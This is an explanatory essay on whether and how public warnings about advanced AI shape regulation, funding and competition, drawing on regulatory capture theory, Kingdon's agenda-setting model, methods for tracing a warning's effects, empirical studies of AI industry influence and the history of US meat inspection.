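# How warnings about advanced AI affect institutions, regulation and competition

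## What a warning can do for an institution, and what regulatory capture means

Researchers and executives who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly warned in public that advanced AI could cause severe harm, and some of these warnings include human extinction. Governments, funders, investors and rival firms react in ways that can change which rules exist, which organisations receive money to study the danger, and which companies prosper. Some critics therefore accuse AI companies of using warnings to bring about regulatory capture, which is, roughly, when an industry bends regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's.

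Many of these speakers have a dual role, in that their advocacy serves both the public aim they state and an organisation they belong to. One example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses a statement in which MIRI warns that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people, with aims that conflict with theirs) would wipe out humanity. MIRI asks for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. If the danger is real and governments listen, the public gains. MIRI also gains, because its subject becomes more important and it has a stronger case for donations and for being heard. MIRI has no AI models to sell, so it has much less money at stake than an executive of a frontier developer (a company that trains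 models at or near the highest level of capability), who also has a dual role.

This doesn't show whether a warning is true. A toxicologist paid by a water-filter company may be right about the dangers of lead. Whether a warning is true, why the speaker gave it and what effects it had are separate questions, and answering one rarely settles another.

Here, a warning is a public statement by a researcher or executive that advanced AI may cause severe harm. This excludes private briefings to officials and complaints about harm that AI already does through biased decisions or surveillance, which Oldenburg and Papyshev assign to a separate camp of critical AI scholars. Executives speak with the authority of a firm whose commercial position depends partly on how listeners respond. Company researchers know the systems at first hand, but their salary and shares give them a financial stake in their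 employer. Academics outside the companies usually have no product at stake, but they are not always fully independent, since they can found a campaign group or depend on a grant-maker with strong views about AI.

### From a warning to an effect

The effect of a warning depends on four steps. First, someone with power has to pay attention to it. Second, an institution has to put the matter on its agenda, the list of things it is trying to do, fund or turn into rules. Third, someone has to design the rule or the new body. Fourth, that rule or body has to change who gains and who loses. Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeded, so proof of an early step doesn't prove a later one. For example, a week of headlines about a chief executive's fears is evidence only of attention.

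Oldenburg and Papyshev hold that "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that a technology will bring, shape institutional agendas, funding priorities and regulation. Their evidence is a close reading of three texts: MIRI's statement; a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to accelerate; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. The reading shows clearly what each camp wants, but it cannot establish that any official or funder acted on these visions.

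The standard account of the middle of the path comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely independently of one another, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop ideas and solutions. The political stream consists of circumstances, such as the national mood, that make action more or less attractive to politicians. Policy changes when someone joins the three streams. The chance to do so, called a policy window, is usually brief. Kingdon called the people who invest time and resources in using it policy entrepreneurs.

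A warning belongs to the problem stream, so it supplies neither a draft bill nor the votes to pass one. Proposals develop in the policy stream, which Kingdon compared to a primeval soup (quoted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*). Specialists try out proposals over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and revise them, often for years, and a few survive. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that solutions may have to exist before policymakers notice the problem, because policymakers often turn to other issues before anyone can consider options from scratch.

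This makes it harder to credit a warning with producing a law. People may have written the law's content years earlier for their own reasons, in which case the warning explains at most why the law passed when it did. Kingdon also drew on earlier work on organisations, known as the garbage can model. He took from it the observation that people often promote solutions out of self-interest, to keep a job or expand a unit, and then look for a problem to attach them to. If that is right, the dual role is normal for people who propose policies and not peculiar to AI researchers.

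Warnings most often fail to change policy at an early stage. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone uses them. A warning can also reach the agenda without leading to a decision. In Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), adoption requires government to select one of several competing ideas and formally make it public policy, which a hearing or a commission of inquiry does not do. The person who gave the warning may then lose control at the design stage. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) point out that Kingdon's account leaves open who the actors in each stream are and how they interact. There is no reason to assume that whoever defined the problem also writes the solution. Opponents can insert exemptions, and an agency can use the new concern to advance an old project of its own.

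In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) describes a more regular sequence, which he finds from the printing press to ChatGPT. People marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and the resulting laws entrench established firms. But a history of scares that led to legislation does not show how many others led to none, and Kingdon's account suggests there were many.

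Kingdon's framework has weaknesses too. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles published between 2014 and 2022 that cited his work or its main summaries, but only 334 of them applied the framework seriously. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, likewise complains that most scholars apply it superficially. It works better as a checklist of necessary conditions than as a predictive theory. Kingdon built it to explain agendas, and later scholars have stretched it to cover decisions and their implementation. It does little to explain the last step, who gains, and the relevant work on that comes from economics.

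### Who gains from a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He acknowledged that some regulation hurts the firms under it, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he thought such cases exceptional. An industry may want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and help with fixing prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, because new firms would come in to share a cash subsidy, while limiting entry protects the profits of existing firms. For example, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former regulator of American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since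 its creation in 1938.

In economics, a barrier to entry is a cost or rule that entrants must bear and that keeps some of them out of a market. It protects incumbents, the firms already established there. Raising rivals' costs, a term Steven Salop and David Scheffman introduced in 1983, is a wider idea. A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, and those competitors may be established firms too.

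Stigler's main example fits the later term well. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. To see whether the pattern held across the country, Stigler fitted an equation of the form

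weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of good roads)

to data from the 48 states. Limits were looser where farmers had many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over distance) and where roads were good. The three variables together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. That is respectable support for the view that economic interests shaped the limits. It is weaker support for the view that railways wrote them, and the variable for roads points towards the public interest, since a state with bad roads has a good reason to keep heavy trucks off them.

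Stigler also thought that politics does not always favour the largest firms, because small firms have more influence in a legislature than in a market. When the American government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how rules that profit a few firms win public support. Baptists campaigned for laws against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought the trade immoral. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they closed legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument, the bootleggers had a financial reason to support those politicians, and the two groups never had to meet. People who warn about AI may resemble either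 group, and a speaker with a dual role can resemble both. The comparison helps to explain why a rule gets enough support to pass, but the bootleggers' profit has no bearing on whether closing bars on Sunday is a good idea.

A rule can achieve its purpose and still burden small firms more than large ones. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point in a reassessment of Stigler, summarised in the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established firms can bear the expense more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market. The same could happen in AI without anyone planning it. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes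 that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will later cover many more, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The size of these costs depends on the law.

### What counts as capture

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in a chapter on it, but nearly all writers on capture mention him. Later scholars have mostly found his claim too strong. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives his sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

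The economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind, from taxes to foreign policy. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are meant to control them. Neither sense suits AI very well, because the broad one covers nearly all of politics and the narrow one presupposes a monopoly and a regulator, while people often argue about whether AI should have a regulator at all.

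The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a more demanding standard. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, regulatory capture is the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The regulation may be a law or the way an agency applies one. Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to supply:

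- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or that it benefited from regulation, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss reject Stigler's proposal to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners always succeeds. They are equally strict about documents. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost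 entirely in name. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a fully demonstrated case, but even there they consider proof of the industry's intent and action elusive.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high bar may lead them to miss real cases. It also limits any analysis that traces the effects of warnings but sets aside the speakers' motives. Strictly, such an analysis can never establish capture, because capture requires intent. It can still rule capture out by showing that policy did not move away from the public interest, or that the industry did nothing that could have moved it. Carpenter and Moss ask whether firms knowingly pushed a rule in a direction that hurts the public, which is a different question from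 whether they are sincere about AI. An executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still know that a particular licensing clause does little except keep competitors out.

Other definitions drop intent. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through identifiable mechanisms. Carpenter himself left intent out of a shorter definition in ProMarket, where he suggested judging the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This test is useful when an agency drifts away from its statute, but not when the industry helped to write the statute. Carpenter and Moss accept that this happens, since Stigler's classic examples were mostly laws that legislatures had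 passed. So when a warning contributes to a new AI law, someone has to defend an account of the public interest on other grounds. Agreement will be hard to reach, because the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

Several things that look like capture don't meet any of the stricter definitions. Lobbying can lead to capture, but a company that lobbies hard and loses has captured nothing. A rule that serves the public is not capture either, even if a company lobbied for it in order to profit, because policy has not moved away from the public interest. Giving a regulator accurate technical information also doesn't count. Wei and colleagues consider some of this desirable, and particularly important in AI, where regulators need the expertise.

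The boundary is least clear where influence works through ideas. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review, uses "cultural capture" to mean social and psychological processes that bias what regulators believe and do. According to its summary, these processes usually matter more than bribery in established democracies. Public warnings could work in this way. An official who has heard for years that only a handful of companies understand the danger may come to see the subject as those companies do. For Carpenter and Moss, a change in the intellectual climate still counts as capture only if it harms the public and stems from firms' deliberate efforts to shape opinion for private benefit. Many warnings about AI come from academics and non-profit groups, which makes the second condition hard to meet.

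Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests have reduced the net benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement. The difference matters for AI because critics often conclude from an allegation of capture that a law should be repealed, which would leave the public worse off if the capture is weak.

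### Capture by weak rules

In Stigler's picture, an industry gets more regulation than the public needs. Moss and Carpenter write at the end of the same volume that the older and more extreme diagnoses of capture no longer have compelling evidence behind them. Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and much of the recent concern is about this. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where organised firms make regulation less robust than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. The firms gain through lower costs and don't need to exclude competitors. One method is to change who has authority over the firms. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two American federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised, which removed the state rules without replacing them with equally strict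 federal ones.

One reason to expect this form more often than the other is that firms can readily agree to push for less regulation, since lower costs help nearly all of them. A barrier to entry divides an industry because it hurts some of its members. AI companies differ in size and in how they release their models, so they would probably split over strict licensing but agree on voluntary standards. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly feared the weak kind of capture, including a retreat to industry self-regulation.

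A warning can therefore serve either form of capture. It may help incumbents against entrants if it is combined with a demand for expensive licences. When it comes with an offer of voluntary commitments instead, it may persuade legislators that the companies are already dealing with the problem, and a binding law may never come to a vote. Much of the public argument considers only the first possibility. Accusations of capture can also serve private interests, since a company that wants no regulation can benefit from claiming that its rivals are trying to capture it. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations made by corporate actors who stood to benefit from them.

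## How to study the effects of a warning without knowing the speaker's motive

Whether a warning about AI is true, why the speaker gave it and what effects it had are separate questions that need different evidence. Critics who accuse AI companies of capture usually confuse them, concluding that an executive's warning was a sales pitch because the executive's company would profit from a rule. Whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon depends on facts about models, laboratories and pathogens. Why an executive warned about it depends on that person's beliefs and incentives. The warning's effects depend on what legislators, funders and competitors did next, and they couldn't be sure of the executive's motive either.

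A warning's motive, accuracy and effects can occur in any combination. For example, an honest but mistaken warning can lead a government to found a useful testing body, and a true warning from someone who only wants attention can have no effect.

### Truth, motive and effect

The genetic fallacy is treating the origin of a claim as proof that the claim is true or false. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise an article in which seventeen researchers argued that far-reaching AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not disclose; one was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI firms. Casper and colleagues call this a red flag, and readers would want to know about it, but it doesn't make the seventeen wrong. Casper and colleagues also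 criticise the article's milestones for research and policy as too vague for anyone to tell when they have been reached, which does bear on whether the seventeen were right.

A speaker's interests are a good reason to check a claim more carefully, especially if few other people can check it, but they can't replace the checking. Companies can profit from reassurance as well as from warnings. Casper and colleagues recount how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. One AI company may profit from saying that AI is dangerous, because the resulting rules would burden its competitors, while another may profit from saying that it isn't, because it would then escape the rules. If profit refuted a claim, both of these claims would be false, which is impossible because they contradict each other.

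People also infer motives from effects, assuming that if a company gained, it must have planned the gain. The philosopher Jon Elster criticized this pattern in the social sciences, above all in Marxist writing, which often explained an institution by how it benefited a ruling class. He objected that a benefit explains an institution only if someone can show how the benefit produced the institution or keeps it in place. Somebody may have foreseen the benefit and acted to get it, or there may be a feedback loop, as in biology, where natural selection preserves organs that help animals survive. If neither exists, the benefit may be an accident.

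Suppose a licensing law follows an executive's warning, and the executive's company then gains market share. The same law and gain could have at least three explanations. The company may have planned them. Officials may have wanted the law for their own reasons, and the company may have been large enough to afford compliance. Or there may have been an unplanned feedback loop, in which journalists and investors reward companies whose leaders warn, those companies grow, and others copy them, so that warnings become common.

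Knowing the speaker's motive wouldn't tell us the warning's effect. A company can ask for a rule purely to hurt its competitors and end up with one that mostly hurts itself.

### Why words reveal little about motive

It is tempting to think that enough speeches and interviews would eventually show whether an executive means it. A simple calculation with invented numbers suggests otherwise. Suppose a listener considers it equally likely that a company leader is sincere (and warns because he or she believes the danger is real) or strategic (and says whatever helps the company). Sincere leaders warn in public with probability 0.8, since a few keep quiet on their lawyers' advice. Strategic leaders warn with probability 0.6, since a warning attracts attention and makes the product sound powerful. The leader then gives a warning. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on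 new evidence,

P(sincere | warning) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

The listener's estimate rises from 50 percent to about 57 percent. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters here (0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33), and it is close to 1 because both kinds of leader usually warn. To reach 95 percent, the listener would need eleven independent pieces of evidence of this strength, and repeated speeches by the same leader are hardly independent.

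With these numbers, silence would be more informative than a warning, because it would lower the probability of sincerity to 33 percent. The result also depends on which leaders warn more often. If strategic leaders warned with probability 0.9, a warning would slightly lower the probability of sincerity, to 47 percent. Nobody has measured these probabilities. Someone who feels certain about an executive's sincerity after a few speeches is in effect assuming that sincere and strategic leaders talk very differently, which seems implausible when both have publicity advisers.

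People with quite different motives can use nearly the same words, as a comparison by Casper and colleagues shows. They set three pleas for more evidence side by side and have the reader guess which is which. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer's 1990 argument against climate action, and one from members of Congress who wrote about an AI bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues use the comparison to show how old the tactic of delay is.

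Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can enforce. Such talk can still carry information when speaker and listener want the same thing, but a company and its regulator often don't. Wei and colleagues, drawing on press reports, note that many companies that support AI regulation in public support it much less in private. This gap makes a public statement alone a poor guide to what a company will do, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because a company can favour regulation in general and dislike a particular bill.

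A costly signal is an act that requires too great a sacrifice for an insincere speaker to imitate. Suppose sincere leaders would give up a profitable product with probability 0.3 and strategic ones with probability 0.03. If a leader gives up the product, the listener's estimate that the leader is sincere rises from 50 percent to 91 percent, a far larger change than the warning produced. If the leader keeps the product, the estimate falls only to 42 percent, since most sincere leaders in the example would keep it too.

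It is hard to find out how much a company really sacrifices by a given act. A company loses little by delaying a product that isn't ready, and the publicity may make up for the loss. It also loses little by letting in an outside inspector if it picks the inspector and can end the arrangement at will. Even a very large sacrifice is evidence only about motive, since people have made great sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false.

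### Five ways to trace an effect

A warning's effects usually leave more evidence than the speaker's motives do. To show that a warning had an effect, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so every method involves estimating it from other evidence.

Process tracing means testing a causal claim by looking for the evidence that each step should have left. Take the claim that a scientist's warning led a government to found a safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models. If the claim is true, officials must have known of the warning before they decided. A budget request for the institute that predates the warning would refute the claim. A later request would support it only slightly, because officials hear about many things that don't influence them. A written record of the minister giving the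 warning as the reason for the funding would be much stronger evidence, since few people would expect to find one if the claim were false. Not finding such a record would weaken the claim only slightly, because ministers often don't record their reasons.

Official acknowledgement of a warning is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Alexander Love's analysis of 854 American federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, it left the binding text unchanged roughly two thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to build a record that would survive a legal challenge. A government may mention a warning in a paper for a similar reason.

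Process tracing works best for showing that a warning contributed to a decision, or that it could not have. It is little help in measuring how large the contribution was, and it depends on what people wrote down. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts because most information about industry influence isn't public.

Preference attainment is how closely a final rule matches what a given party asked for. Suppose a first draft covers AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, a company asks for a threshold of $500 million, and the law sets $400 million. One simple score is

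(final − first draft) / (request − first draft) = (400 − 100) / (500 − 100) = 0.75

So the company got three quarters of the change it wanted. The score makes different cases comparable and requires the analyst to specify exactly what the company wanted. But it only measures how closely the outcome matches the company's request, and a close match can have many causes. Legislators may have raised the threshold because universities complained. The company may also have asked for $500 million in the hope of getting $300 million, in which case the score understates its success. Or it may have asked for something else in private.

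This problem affects the whole literature on regulatory capture. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observes that several generations of researchers have found correlations between regulation and the regulated industry's wishes, but that few could show that these reflected capture. An agency may be representing people who happen to agree with the industry, it may have sensible reasons to give some firms' circumstances more weight, or the industry's interest may coincide with the public's on that point. Carpenter and Moss, who edited the volume containing the chapter, note that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to establish a well-specified causal claim (reported in Wallach's review of the volume).

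Comparing company submissions with legal text gives more detailed evidence. The analyst checks successive drafts of the law for passages that match a company's consultation response and appear only after it arrived. A matching odd phrase, exact number or mistake is good evidence that the drafters used the submission. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence, because everyone in a field uses the same terms, and the company and the legislature may both have copied a published standard. Even if a perfect match shows where the words came from, the drafters might have written an equivalent rule anyway.

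Such comparisons have produced mixed results in research on American rulemaking. Tran and colleagues recount that early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through public comments. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues later found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses influence final rules more than others do. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments found at best weak associations between requests and final rules. Written comments are also only one channel of influence, and most of what lobbyists say never reaches a public file. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

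Event studies of share prices use investors' reactions to estimate who will gain. The analyst first works out from past data how a share normally moves with the market, and then calculates the abnormal return on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b describe the share's usual behaviour. If a is 0 and b is 1.2, and the market rises by 1 percent while the share rises by 4 percent, the abnormal return is 2.8 percent. Whether that return is meaningful depends on how much the share moves on ordinary days. The method also works only if the news surprised investors and no other important news came out that day. Executives who have been warning about AI for years seldom surprise investors with another warning.

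Event studies can show that investors expected a company to gain, but not why. A warning may raise a share price because investors foresee rules that keep competitors out, or because they infer that the company's models are very capable. Investors may also be wrong, and their profits don't measure whether the public is better off. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares for most of the period in which their leaders gave warnings, so event studies of those years have to rely on listed partners, suppliers and competitors, at least until Anthropic's listing in 2026.

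Comparing places or firms that received a warning with others that did not comes closest to an experiment. Suppose prominent scientists give warnings in one country, which then raises its spending on AI safety research from $10 million to $40 million. In a similar country without such warnings, spending rises from $10 million to $25 million. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of $15 million, half the $30 million estimate from a before-and-after comparison in the first country alone.

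The estimate depends on the assumption that spending in both countries would have risen equally without the warning. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because warnings reach other countries within hours. If officials in the second country also read them, $15 million is too low. Comparisons between companies have a different weakness, which is that companies choose whether to warn, and those that do probably already differed from the others in staff, investors and products.

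### What researchers have measured so far

Three studies have collected systematic data on how industry tries to influence AI policy. None measured a policy outcome, so none can show that an attempt succeeded. They are more useful for deciding where to look for influence.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, before most AI laws existed, so their results are an early baseline. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people or groups from American civil society and four policy specialists in Europe. They sought a range of political views, but contacted nobody who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy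 such as lobbying and private meetings in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management (withholding or selecting what officials get to know) in 9.

Most of these experts did not believe that American AI policy already reflected capture. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One pointed out that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, a reason that would no longer apply once they had. The other thought that talk of regulatory barriers to entry made no sense when the billion-dollar cost of a training run already keeps entrants out.

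Fifteen experts considered agenda-setting important, but that count doesn't measure how often companies try it or how often it works. The table may have reminded experts of things they wouldn't have raised themselves, and their judgements aren't independent, because they work in the same small field and read the same news. To judge whether a company's framing changed a debate, an expert would also have to know how the debate would have gone without it, which experts can't observe any better than other people can. But experts can make claims specific enough to trace. For example, interviewees feared that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, would set the agenda for regulation, and researchers can now compare those policies with the laws that followed.

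News reports are easier to collect than interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles against a list of 27 mechanisms of corporate capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from a systematic search around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 were a random sample of articles that researchers had shared in a private forum, where they had deliberately collected stories about regulation and capture. Summaries of the study wrongly describe all 100 articles as coverage of the four events.

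The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum and 3 percent of those from Reuters. The "revolving door", in which officials take jobs in industry or the reverse, appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Even the Reuters articles were selected for having words such as "regulat", "antitrust" or "openai" in their titles, so the finding that 64 of the 75 contained some mechanism of capture isn't an estimate of how common capture is.

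Two researchers coded each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one mechanism in common for 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. Discussion catches passages that one coder overlooked, but it doesn't show that another pair of researchers would reach a figure close to 249.

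Some of the mechanisms also do not easily fit the stricter definitions of capture. A company that disregards copyright law, for example, breaks a rule rather than turning it to its own advantage. Warnings barely appear in the results. Birhane and colleagues grouped the arguments that companies and officials used to justify capture into 11 narratives, and none of them is a warning that AI could cause severe harm. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). This fits the view that the industry more often aims for weak regulation. It is not strong evidence that warnings never serve capture, because the coders were looking for excuses to avoid rules and might not have counted a request for rules as relevant.

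Birhane and colleagues say their results do not address correlations or causal effects between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers says they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, but adds that the attempts seem to hint at one. Coding more articles wouldn't establish causation, because journalists report a meeting between a minister and a chief executive when it is news and seldom report the many meetings that changed nothing. To do that, researchers would need cases with and without the meeting, and the same measure of the outcome in both.

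Tran and colleagues studied the written comments that anyone can send to an American federal agency, which don't pass through journalists. They wanted to know whether businesses practise "information capture", the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for gaining an advantage over other participants through the sheer volume of technical material. They collected 40 AI-related dockets (files on a proposed rule or a request for information), each of which had led to some government response such as a report or guidance. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. After removing duplicates, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract every source that a commenter cited.

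A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Comments of the same length from universities contained 2.4 times as many, those from civil society organisations 2.3 times, those from government bodies 2.2 times and those from trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses weren't unusual in citing their own work. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities.

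Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems fair for comments, but citations are a poor measure of the advantage that worries critics most, a developer's knowledge of its own models. A company can describe an unpublished test result without citing anything, or raise it in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has far more influence than other groups through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also don't know how the citations affected officials, and many of the dockets never led to a regulation that could be used to test influence.

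Tran and colleagues nonetheless draw conclusions about motive in places. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who keep a range of options open, although their data don't record which options a comment supports. They also suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, partly because companies cite so little evidence themselves. That may be true, but a company could also cite little because it relies on its own experience, or because it leaves legal and official sources to its trade association, a division of labour that Tran and colleagues themselves propose.

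### Five questions for each case

An account of a single warning can leave the speaker's motive open and still answer five questions.

1. **What did the speaker warn of, and what did he or she request?** The exact words and their date matter, because speakers and critics tend to reinterpret a warning once they know what followed. Some warnings contain no request at all, and then there is nothing against which to measure preference attainment.
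2. **Which institution changed, and by what traceable steps?** A law, a budget or a new agency counts as a change, and headlines don't. Each step towards it needs its own evidence, and older drafts or plans may show that the change was already under way.
3. **Who gained or lost, against a stated counterfactual?** If a company's revenue doubled after its leader gave a warning, but its competitors' revenue doubled too, the warning probably had little to do with it. Stating the counterfactual allows other people to dispute it.
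4. **Did the outcome match the request?** A close match is consistent with influence and also with coincidence. A poor match counts against the claim that the speaker controlled the result, unless there is evidence that he or she privately wanted something else.
5. **Could outsiders check the warning?** They may have been able to test the model themselves, or they may have had only the company's word. This bears on whether the warning was true, but it matters for influence as well, because officials who can't check a claim have to rely on the company that made it.

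## Earlier industries that asked to be regulated: meat, refrigerants and tobacco

Most laws on advanced AI are too new for anyone to know who will gain from them, but the outcomes are known for some older industries. The large Chicago meat packers, the chemical company DuPont and the cigarette maker Philip Morris all came to support rules on their own products, and all stood to profit. The five questions have much fuller answers for these cases than for AI: what the company asked for, what changed, who gained, whether the outcome matched the request, and whether outsiders could check the claims.

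### Meat inspection, 1891 to 1906

The packers became interested in inspection after losing foreign customers. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, fearing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked pork. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. The economist Patrick Newman recounts in *Playing the Defense* (2024) that the big Chicago firms (Armour, Swift and Morris) at first hesitated to ask for federal inspection, because asking would look like admitting that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they realised that customers would treat a federal stamp as a guarantee.

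The meatpackers also changed their minds about who should pay for inspection. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' expense. By 1890 they wanted taxpayers to pay, and under the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 taxpayers did. The act made inspection compulsory for exports and optional for meat that crossed state lines. Exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. But the inspectors also condemned diseased animals, at the packers' cost, and the packers secretly sold some of the condemned meat at home.

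The packers' competitors wanted federal action too. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1992) ties the 1891 Act to the fears of farmers who sold livestock to the large packers and of local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago.

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about filth and disease in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge then wrote a bill that made inspection compulsory for interstate trade, let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules, and charged the packers for all of it. The packers' allies in the House of Representatives redrafted it so that taxpayers would pay. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told a House committee that the packers would accept any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also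 complained that smaller firms outside the inspection system had no animals condemned and could therefore sell more cheaply. The final Act kept public funding and extended inspection to interstate trade, so the packers got both things they wanted. The funding clause is good evidence of their influence, because it appeared only after their allies took over the draft.

The meatpackers did not get everything they wanted, as Legal History Blog (2018) notes in discussing whether they could challenge officials' decisions in court. But when the Secretary of Agriculture promised a gathering of packers the most severe inspection on earth, they applauded and asked him to enforce it uniformly.

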